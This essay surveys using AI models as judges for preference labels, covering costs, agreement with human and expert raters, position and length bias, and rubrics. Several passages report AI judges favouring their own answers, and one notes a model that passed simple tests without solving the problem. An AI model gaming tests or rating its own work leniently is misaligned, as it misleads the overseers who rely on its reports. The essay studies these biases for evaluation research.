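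To test the simulator, the team ranked the methods twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. Part of that agreement came from models the team hadn't trained, such as GPT-4. For those models, only the judges differed between the two rankings. Without them, the correlation was 0.94.

A simulator that ranks methods well can still produce poor training data. The table shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003:

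| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 44% |
| Simulated, with added noise | 43% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Human | 55% |

Using the noisy labels saved 98% of the cost but produced no improvement. The consistent GPT-4 labels produced a little over half the gain that human labels did. These results are less encouraging than Lee and colleagues', though the two projects used different models and tasks, and each trained only a few models.

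### A million judgements from GPT-4

The largest of these early datasets was *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), from a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University. They wrote that limits on time, labour and human ability had kept public preference datasets small or confined to narrow topics. They used AI feedback because it was cheaper to expand and because they expected its quality to rise as the judging models improved.

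They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 rated all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. That makes just over a million ratings of 255,864 answers. GPT-4 also gave reasons for its ratings and wrote a separate critique of every answer. The ratings yield 340,025 pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human dataset in the team's comparison. (Four answers to every instruction would allow about 384,000 pairs, so ties probably account for the rest.)

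The paper gives no total cost, but a rough minimum can be estimated from its average text lengths. If GPT-4 rated each quality in a separate request, at the prices Lee and colleagues used, reading the answers for the ratings would have cost about $10,800 and writing the critiques about $6,000. That is around 5 cents per pair, not counting the rating instructions and GPT-4's written reasons. At the 30 cents per pair that Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers, human labels would have cost $102,000, without any critiques.

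To see how well GPT-4's ratings reflected human taste, Cui and colleagues trained reward models on them and tested these on four sets of human judgements:

| Test set | GPT-4 ratings only | With human datasets added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford, Reddit votes | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% |

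The human data seems to help a good deal on the first three tests, which came from the same three sources as the added datasets. It made almost no difference on WebGPT, which wasn't used in training. So the human labels mostly taught the reward model what particular groups of annotators liked. That is useful to a company that cares about one particular group, such as its customers, but much less useful to someone building a general-purpose chatbot.

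GPT-4 also agreed with individual student annotators slightly more often than the students agreed with each other, 59.7% of the time compared with about 56%. These rates count ties as a third option, so random guessing would give 33%.

### The price of an AI label

Published savings range from about 12-fold to about 700-fold. The largest comes from *HRLAIF* (2024), which used the cheaper gpt-3.5-turbo to judge nine answers to a prompt at once. That cost ¥0.32, or less than ¥0.01 for each of the 36 possible pairs.

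| Estimate | Human label | AI label | Human ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12 |
| Dubois and colleagues, evaluation | $0.30 | $0.012 | 25 |
| Dubois and colleagues, training | $0.30 | $0.006 | 50 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.30 | ¥0.009 | 709 |

Much of the spread is unrelated to AI. The ¥6.30 pays three people to label each pair, and with one person the last ratio would be about 236. The paper also puts the human cost of a nine-answer prompt at about ¥150, although 36 pairs at ¥6.30 come to ¥227. Using the ¥150 figure, the saving is 469-fold.

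The cheap labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A revised procedure raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and cost ¥0.35 per prompt, only 9% more than before.

Prices for using language models have fallen since then. OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports the same price for GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic announced it for Claude Sonnet 5. Suppose that a judge reads 2,000 tokens, enough for a prompt, two long answers and instructions, and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning:

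2,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.014

The label costs 1.4 cents, and the written reasoning accounts for 1 cent of it. The next table compares this with a cheaper model, a more expensive one, and the human examples from earlier sections:

| Judge | One label | 64,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0007 | $45 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.014 | $896 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.056 | $3,584 |
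| One generalist | $1.50 | $96,000 |
| Three experts | $253 | $16.2 million |

Fable 5.2 costs half as much for work sent in batches, which suits labelling because the labels aren't needed immediately. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, a human preference costs from about $1 to over $10, while an AI preference costs less than a cent.

The AI label in the last row of the table costs about 1/18,000 as much as the expert comparison, but it saves money only if the model can judge what the experts were hired to judge.

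### What the price leaves out

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AI feedback as trading one cost for another. Developers no longer pay for the human labels it replaces, but they have to write principles for what the model should look for and design the labelling procedure.

Small changes to the labeling prompt can matter. Lee and colleagues tried eleven kinds of prompt for judging summaries. Labels from a prompt with detailed instructions and written reasoning matched human choices 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a plain question. Despite this small difference, people preferred summaries from the model trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time. The plain question would have cost less per label, since the labeling model reads less and writes no reasoning.

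Finding the best prompt also required human labels. The team tested its prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task that people had already judged. Buying 3,500 such labels at 67 cents each would cost $2,345. In 2023, having GPT-4 label all 92,000 pairs in the public summary dataset would have cost about $5,300 by the team's formula. At $2 and $10 per million tokens, the same work costs about $420. As AI labels became cheaper, the human check went from less than half their cost to more than five times as much. A lab that skips the check saves most of the combined cost, but has no direct evidence that the AI labels match its annotators' preferences.

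Repeated runs also raise the cost. Having the model judge each pair in both orders doubles the cost from 1.4 cents to 2.8. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 16 lines of reasoning in each order and averaging the verdicts, which would cost about 45 cents per pair at 1.4 cents a run. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. The random sampling may have produced poorer reasoning, which would explain why averaging didn't make the labels more reliable, as it usually does with several people's votes.

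A smaller judge is cheaper but less accurate. The large PaLM 2 matched human choices on summaries 78.0% of the time, the middle size 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. The judge's size had less effect on the final model. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time when the smallest judge supplied the labels and 71% of the time when the large one did, a difference that could be due to chance.

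### Doing without the reward model

With AI judges, it is affordable to judge every attempt the policy makes, which removes much of the reason for having a reward model. Judging the 256,000 attempts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would cost $384,000 with people at $1.50 per attempt, but about $3,600 with an AI model at 1.4 cents per attempt.

Lee and colleagues tested this by having the smallest PaLM 2 model score every attempt from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge had labelled pairs to train a reward model. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred those made without a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Scoring each new answer directly also avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date. However, the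 lab has to pay for the judging again in every training run, whereas it can reuse a reward model without buying more labels.

Developers have since used AI judges for more than replacing human comparisons. The RLHF Book describes how these judges now also evaluate finished models and grade answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Rubrics allow developers to use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer, but an expert usually has to write the criteria, which brings back some of the cost of human work.

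## When can AI feedback stand in for human judgement?

AI feedback can often replace human labels when the question is narrow and the standard is clear. On such questions, some AI judges agree with specialists about as often as the specialists agree with one another. AI feedback is riskier when the judge has a consistent bias that training can exploit, such as favoring long answers. Labs can limit the risk by sending some comparisons to people, or by paying experts to write problems and grading criteria rather than choose between answers.

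### Three tests that can disagree

The simplest test of an AI label is whether a person would have given the same one. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators picked the better answer or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched their verdicts 68.8% of the time.

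That is a weak result, because always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0%. The judges declared far fewer ties than people did, and people saw a tie in 94.6% of the safety comparisons. One person labelled each pair and another reviewed the work, so it is unknown how often a second annotator would have matched the first.

Another test is to train a model on the labels and have people judge its answers. In the Google experiment described earlier, summarisers trained on AI labels were as good as those trained on human labels, but in the Stanford experiment AI labels produced only about half the gain that human labels did. Both experiments date from 2023, and most newer studies of AI judges look only at the judges' verdicts, without training a model on them.

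Where a program can establish the right answer, researchers can measure a judge's accuracy directly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether answers obeyed simple instructions, such as using no commas, and whether computer programs would pass particular tests. The last column shows how many times as likely a judge was to overlook a failed test when it had written the program itself:

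| Judge | Accuracy on instructions | Accuracy on code | Own failures overlooked, relative to others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 95% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 79% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 77% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89% | 46% | 1.5 |

As a judge, the smallest Gemma model was almost as accurate as GPT-5 on instructions but less accurate than chance on code. A judge's accuracy on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

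The tests can give different results because they penalise different mistakes. Suppose one judge picks the wrong answer at random in 30 pairs out of 100, while another is wrong in only 15 but always favours the longer answer. The second agrees with people more often. But random mistakes partly cancel out in training, whereas a policy can exploit a preference for length by writing longer answers. Training on the second judge's labels could therefore produce a worse model.

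An AI judge's agreement with human annotators can also differ from its accuracy when the annotators are wrong. If they accept a convincing but false answer, a judge that catches the error gets a lower agreement score.

### What AI judges get wrong

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave an early account of several faults in LLM judges. All the judges it tested strongly favoured answers in a particular position, usually the first. It also reported that judges can favour long answers and may favour their own.

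The order of the answers now affects stronger judges' verdicts much less. Mikhailov and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the same position won both times. This happened in 49% of verdicts by the small model Qwen2.5 7B, but in only 3% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5% by Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% by GPT-5.

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the AI judge each pair in both orders and call a tie if the winners differ, as Pombal and colleagues did in their pairwise tests. Neither position then has an advantage, but each label takes two judgements and some pairs have no winner.

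Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may be better. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and AI judges chose it in 64.9%. On overall quality, judges and people differed by 0.2 percentage points when the answers had similar lengths. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did.

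*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger association. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising American physicians, then each model ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length went with a rise of 1.31 places. Some of that rise may be deserved, since the judges also had to score completeness. But the paper cites an earlier experiment in which long medical answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions.

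Researchers often correct for length statistically after the judging, as in Google's experiment. This measures the finished model more fairly, but the model has already learned from the uncorrected labels.

### A preference for its own answers

If a model ranks its own answer first, the answer may simply be the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer:

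self-preference = average rank from other judges − rank from its own judge

If the others place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it second, the self-preference is 3 places. The average across all eight judges was 1.22 places:

| Judge | Self-preference, in places | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
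| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers highest, which may be why it looks the most biased in the last column. Qwen 3.8 27B almost always ranked its own answers low, but slightly higher than the other judges did.

The other judges are also language models and may be wrong, which weakens the measure. A physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so it isn't clear which judge's rankings are closest to a doctor's.

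Two attempts to reduce self-preference made little difference. Telling the judges who had written each answer, which they hadn't known before, reduced it from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. Removing the five scoring criteria left it at 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. The models probably respond to a familiar style or line of reasoning, which is still there when names are hidden.

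GPT-5's ratio of 20 in the coding test is more troubling, because the right answers are known in that test. Its own mistakes might have been harder to spot, since it wrote better programs than most of the other models. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard they were to judge. The ratio still ranged from 7 to 15 in three of the four groups, although it fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, so a large ratio is compatible with 97% accuracy.

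AI judges seem to favour their own answers less when they judge several qualities separately. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that comparing answers one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. They used two AI judges to find pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. They then measured how often other models picked their own answer from such pairs, and subtracted a baseline taken from pairs that did not include that model's answers.

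This may reduce agreement with people. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked about each criterion in a separate request and required a written reason, the judges' average macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to ties and to wins for either answer, fell by 3.0 points compared with asking for everything together. Without written reasons, separate requests made almost no difference.

### When several judges make the same mistake

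Using judges from different companies reduces the effect of each judge's preference for its own answers. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction test, a majority vote of five judges was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, averages scores from three companies' models. At most one of the three can have produced any given answer, and that model's preference for its own answers moved the average by only about 0.01 points.

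A panel can't remove a preference that all its members share, and *M-GATE*'s measurement can't detect one. Mikhailov and colleagues found many shared mistakes. Their five best judges disagreed with people on 38% of comparisons. If the mistakes had been independent, all five would have been wrong together less than 1% of the time, but they gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. A majority vote of the five matched people 68.2% of the time, slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

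A model trained on a judge's labels can learn these mistakes, and evaluating the model with the same judge may hide them. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on data those judges generated.

Asking an AI judge to explain its verdicts doesn't reliably expose its errors. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the explanations for wrong verdicts. People could tell which verdict the judge had given in 87% of cases, while the explanation pointed to the correct verdict in 2%. A reviewer who wants to catch such mistakes has to read the answers as well, which uses up most of the time the AI label was meant to save.

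### Do AI judges match experts?

The most evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, 13 of which reported how often an LLM judge agreed with experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

The result can change a lot depending on how agreement is defined. One judge in the review matched at least one expert 83% of the time, but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first measure is easier to meet because the judge can match any one of several experts.

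Measuring an AI judge's agreement with the majority of annotators can also make it look better than it is. Annotators usually agree with the majority of their colleagues more often than with any one colleague, so a judge no better than a person can seem better if human agreement is measured between individuals.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring physicians against their colleagues too. The best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.694, compared with 0.709 for the physicians. Pairs of physicians agreed less, at 0.612 on average.

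On broader questions, doctors and models can disagree much more. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study, based on real cases, in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI judges. In another study it cites, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

In law, experts often disagree with each other. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had three legal experts rate 50 simulated mediations on three measures. On the parties' satisfaction, the experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.344, while the models' agreement with the experts' majority ranged from 0.229 to 0.358. The experts agreed more on the risk of a lawsuit, at 0.613, and the models reached a similar level. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found only fair agreement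 between open models and one legal expert in a test of just 30 documents, and the models often gave contradictory answers on the same document.

Scientists' judgements of whole research reports vary even more. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate training in computing or AI compared ten pairs of AI-written reports. Two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, while GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, even a perfect judge would match an individual expert only about 70% of the time. But with only ten pairs, GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%.

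AI judges are better suited to narrower scientific questions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used AI judges for tasks such as deciding whether a formula matched the published one. The judges' agreement with five domain experts fell within the range of the experts' agreement with each other.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

A lab can use AI for most comparisons and save its experts for the rest. Suppose it needs 100,000 comparisons, an expert charges $50 for each and an AI label costs 1.4 cents:

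| Method | Expert labels | AI labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | $5,000,000 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
| Experts for 10% | $500,000 | $1,260 | $501,260 |
| AI only | $0 | $1,400 | $1,400 |

Nearly all the remaining cost comes from the experts. Each additional 1% of comparisons sent to them adds about $50,000, so the choice of which comparisons to send matters far more than the price of the AI label.

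Asking an AI judge to say when it is unsure may not work. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians declined to answer more often as questions became harder, but seven of the nine AI judges declined at most 0.51% of the time, and the two strongest never declined.

A lab could instead have the AI judge each pair in both orders and send the pair to an expert if the verdict changes. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 12.6% of its verdicts in Mikhailov and colleagues' test. At that rate, the lab would send 12,600 pairs to experts and pay about $633,000, including $2,800 for judging every pair twice.

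It could also look for disagreement between judges. Removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests, so disagreement does help locate unreliable verdicts. But this method would miss every mistake the judges share. At the 8.9% rate found earlier, the judges would share a mistake on 8,900 of 100,000 comparisons. People had seen a tie in more than half of the cases behind that rate, so many of these mistakes might do little harm.

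To catch the others, the lab needs experts to check some comparisons on which the judges agree. Checking a random sample of 1,000 would cost $50,000, and the lab could use the results to estimate an error rate of around 10% to within about two percentage points.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of human and AI labels, then chooses the mixture with the best predicted result. This targets the reward model's quality directly, since a doubtful comparison isn't always worth paying a person to label. The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. But a lab first needs comparisons labelled by both people and AI to train the predictor, so the method suits large projects better than small ones.

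### Paying for a check instead of a choice

For some tasks, a lab can replace preference labels with a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as a unit test for a program or the known answer to a maths problem. The lab pays people only once to write each problem and its check.

If an expert paid $111 an hour takes two hours to write a problem and its check, the wages come to $222, the same as for four of the 30-minute expert comparisons in the earlier example. If the model attempts the problem 100 times during training, the labor cost is $2.22 per attempt.

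An automatic check covers only what its author thought to test. A model rewarded for passing two simple tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem, as the earlier experiment on misleading programs showed. There may be no automatic check for a business plan or medical advice.

Rubrics extend the idea to such tasks. An AI judge decides whether each answer meets each of the expert's criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. Some criteria describe mistakes, and a chatbot loses points for making them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that 262 physicians were involved, about one for every 19 conversations.

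Once the criteria exist, the lab can reuse them for every new model. If a physician paid $111 an hour took one minute per criterion, grading one model's answers would cost about $90,000. An AI judge at 1.4 cents per criterion would cost about $680.

But even when physicians word the criteria carefully, the grading still depends on the judge. After adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness, Pombal and colleagues found that it scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher on HealthBench than a panel of five AI judges did. The smallest Gemma model scored itself almost 11 points higher. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication or when to refer someone for emergency care than on criteria about accuracy.

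Labs can use rubrics for training as well as testing. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues rewarded a model for meeting the criteria in a rubric. Language models wrote the rubrics, guided by reference answers, so the project needed little new expert work. On medical questions, rewarding the model this way produced better results than having a judge give each answer a single overall mark.

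People take much longer to write a rubric than to make a comparison. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 凤凰网 feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes a project in which people wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took several hours.

The saving depends on how many answers are graded with the same rubric. If a rubric takes eight hours to write, it costs $360 at $45 an hour, the bottom of the pay range advertised to one of these workers. That is $45 per answer for eight answers, about as many as InstructGPT generated for each prompt, and 36 cents per answer for 1,000, plus the cost of AI grading.

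### Will labs need fewer people?

One view is that demand for human judgement will shrink as AI judges improve. AI judges are also much cheaper, which encourages labs to replace people. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two AI judges to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. If judges can match physicians and language models can write rubrics, labs may eventually need experts only for occasional checks. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes Mercor's contractors as helping to make their own jobs obsolete.

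The opposing view is that people will move to work that models can't yet do. 凤凰网 describes labs that want rubrics only for problems their models fail to solve, so contractors first have to find such a problem. On other projects, teams of lawyers or consultants have to invent a company, produce a hundred or more documents about it, and then set tasks that the model fails. As models improve, these problems should become harder to find, so each one should take more human time.

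Current spending supports the second view, since Mercor still pays out more than $4 million a day. But The Star reports that this money is split among 30,000 contractors, or about $133 each a day, which is little more than an hour's work at the company's average rate. Harder work doesn't always pay more. One contractor told 凤凰网 that a later project required her to defeat the model as well as write rubrics, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less.

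Tight deadlines can also undermine the data labs pay for. One retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half. She then turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to write a question they couldn't answer, which the data companies forbid.

I expect labs to buy fewer routine comparisons, because AI labels are already good enough for many of them and cost much less. Demand for harder annotation work is likely to last as long as experts can find mistakes that models and AI judges miss. It is uncertain whether this work will require more hours in total, since one good problem or rubric can replace many separate judgements.
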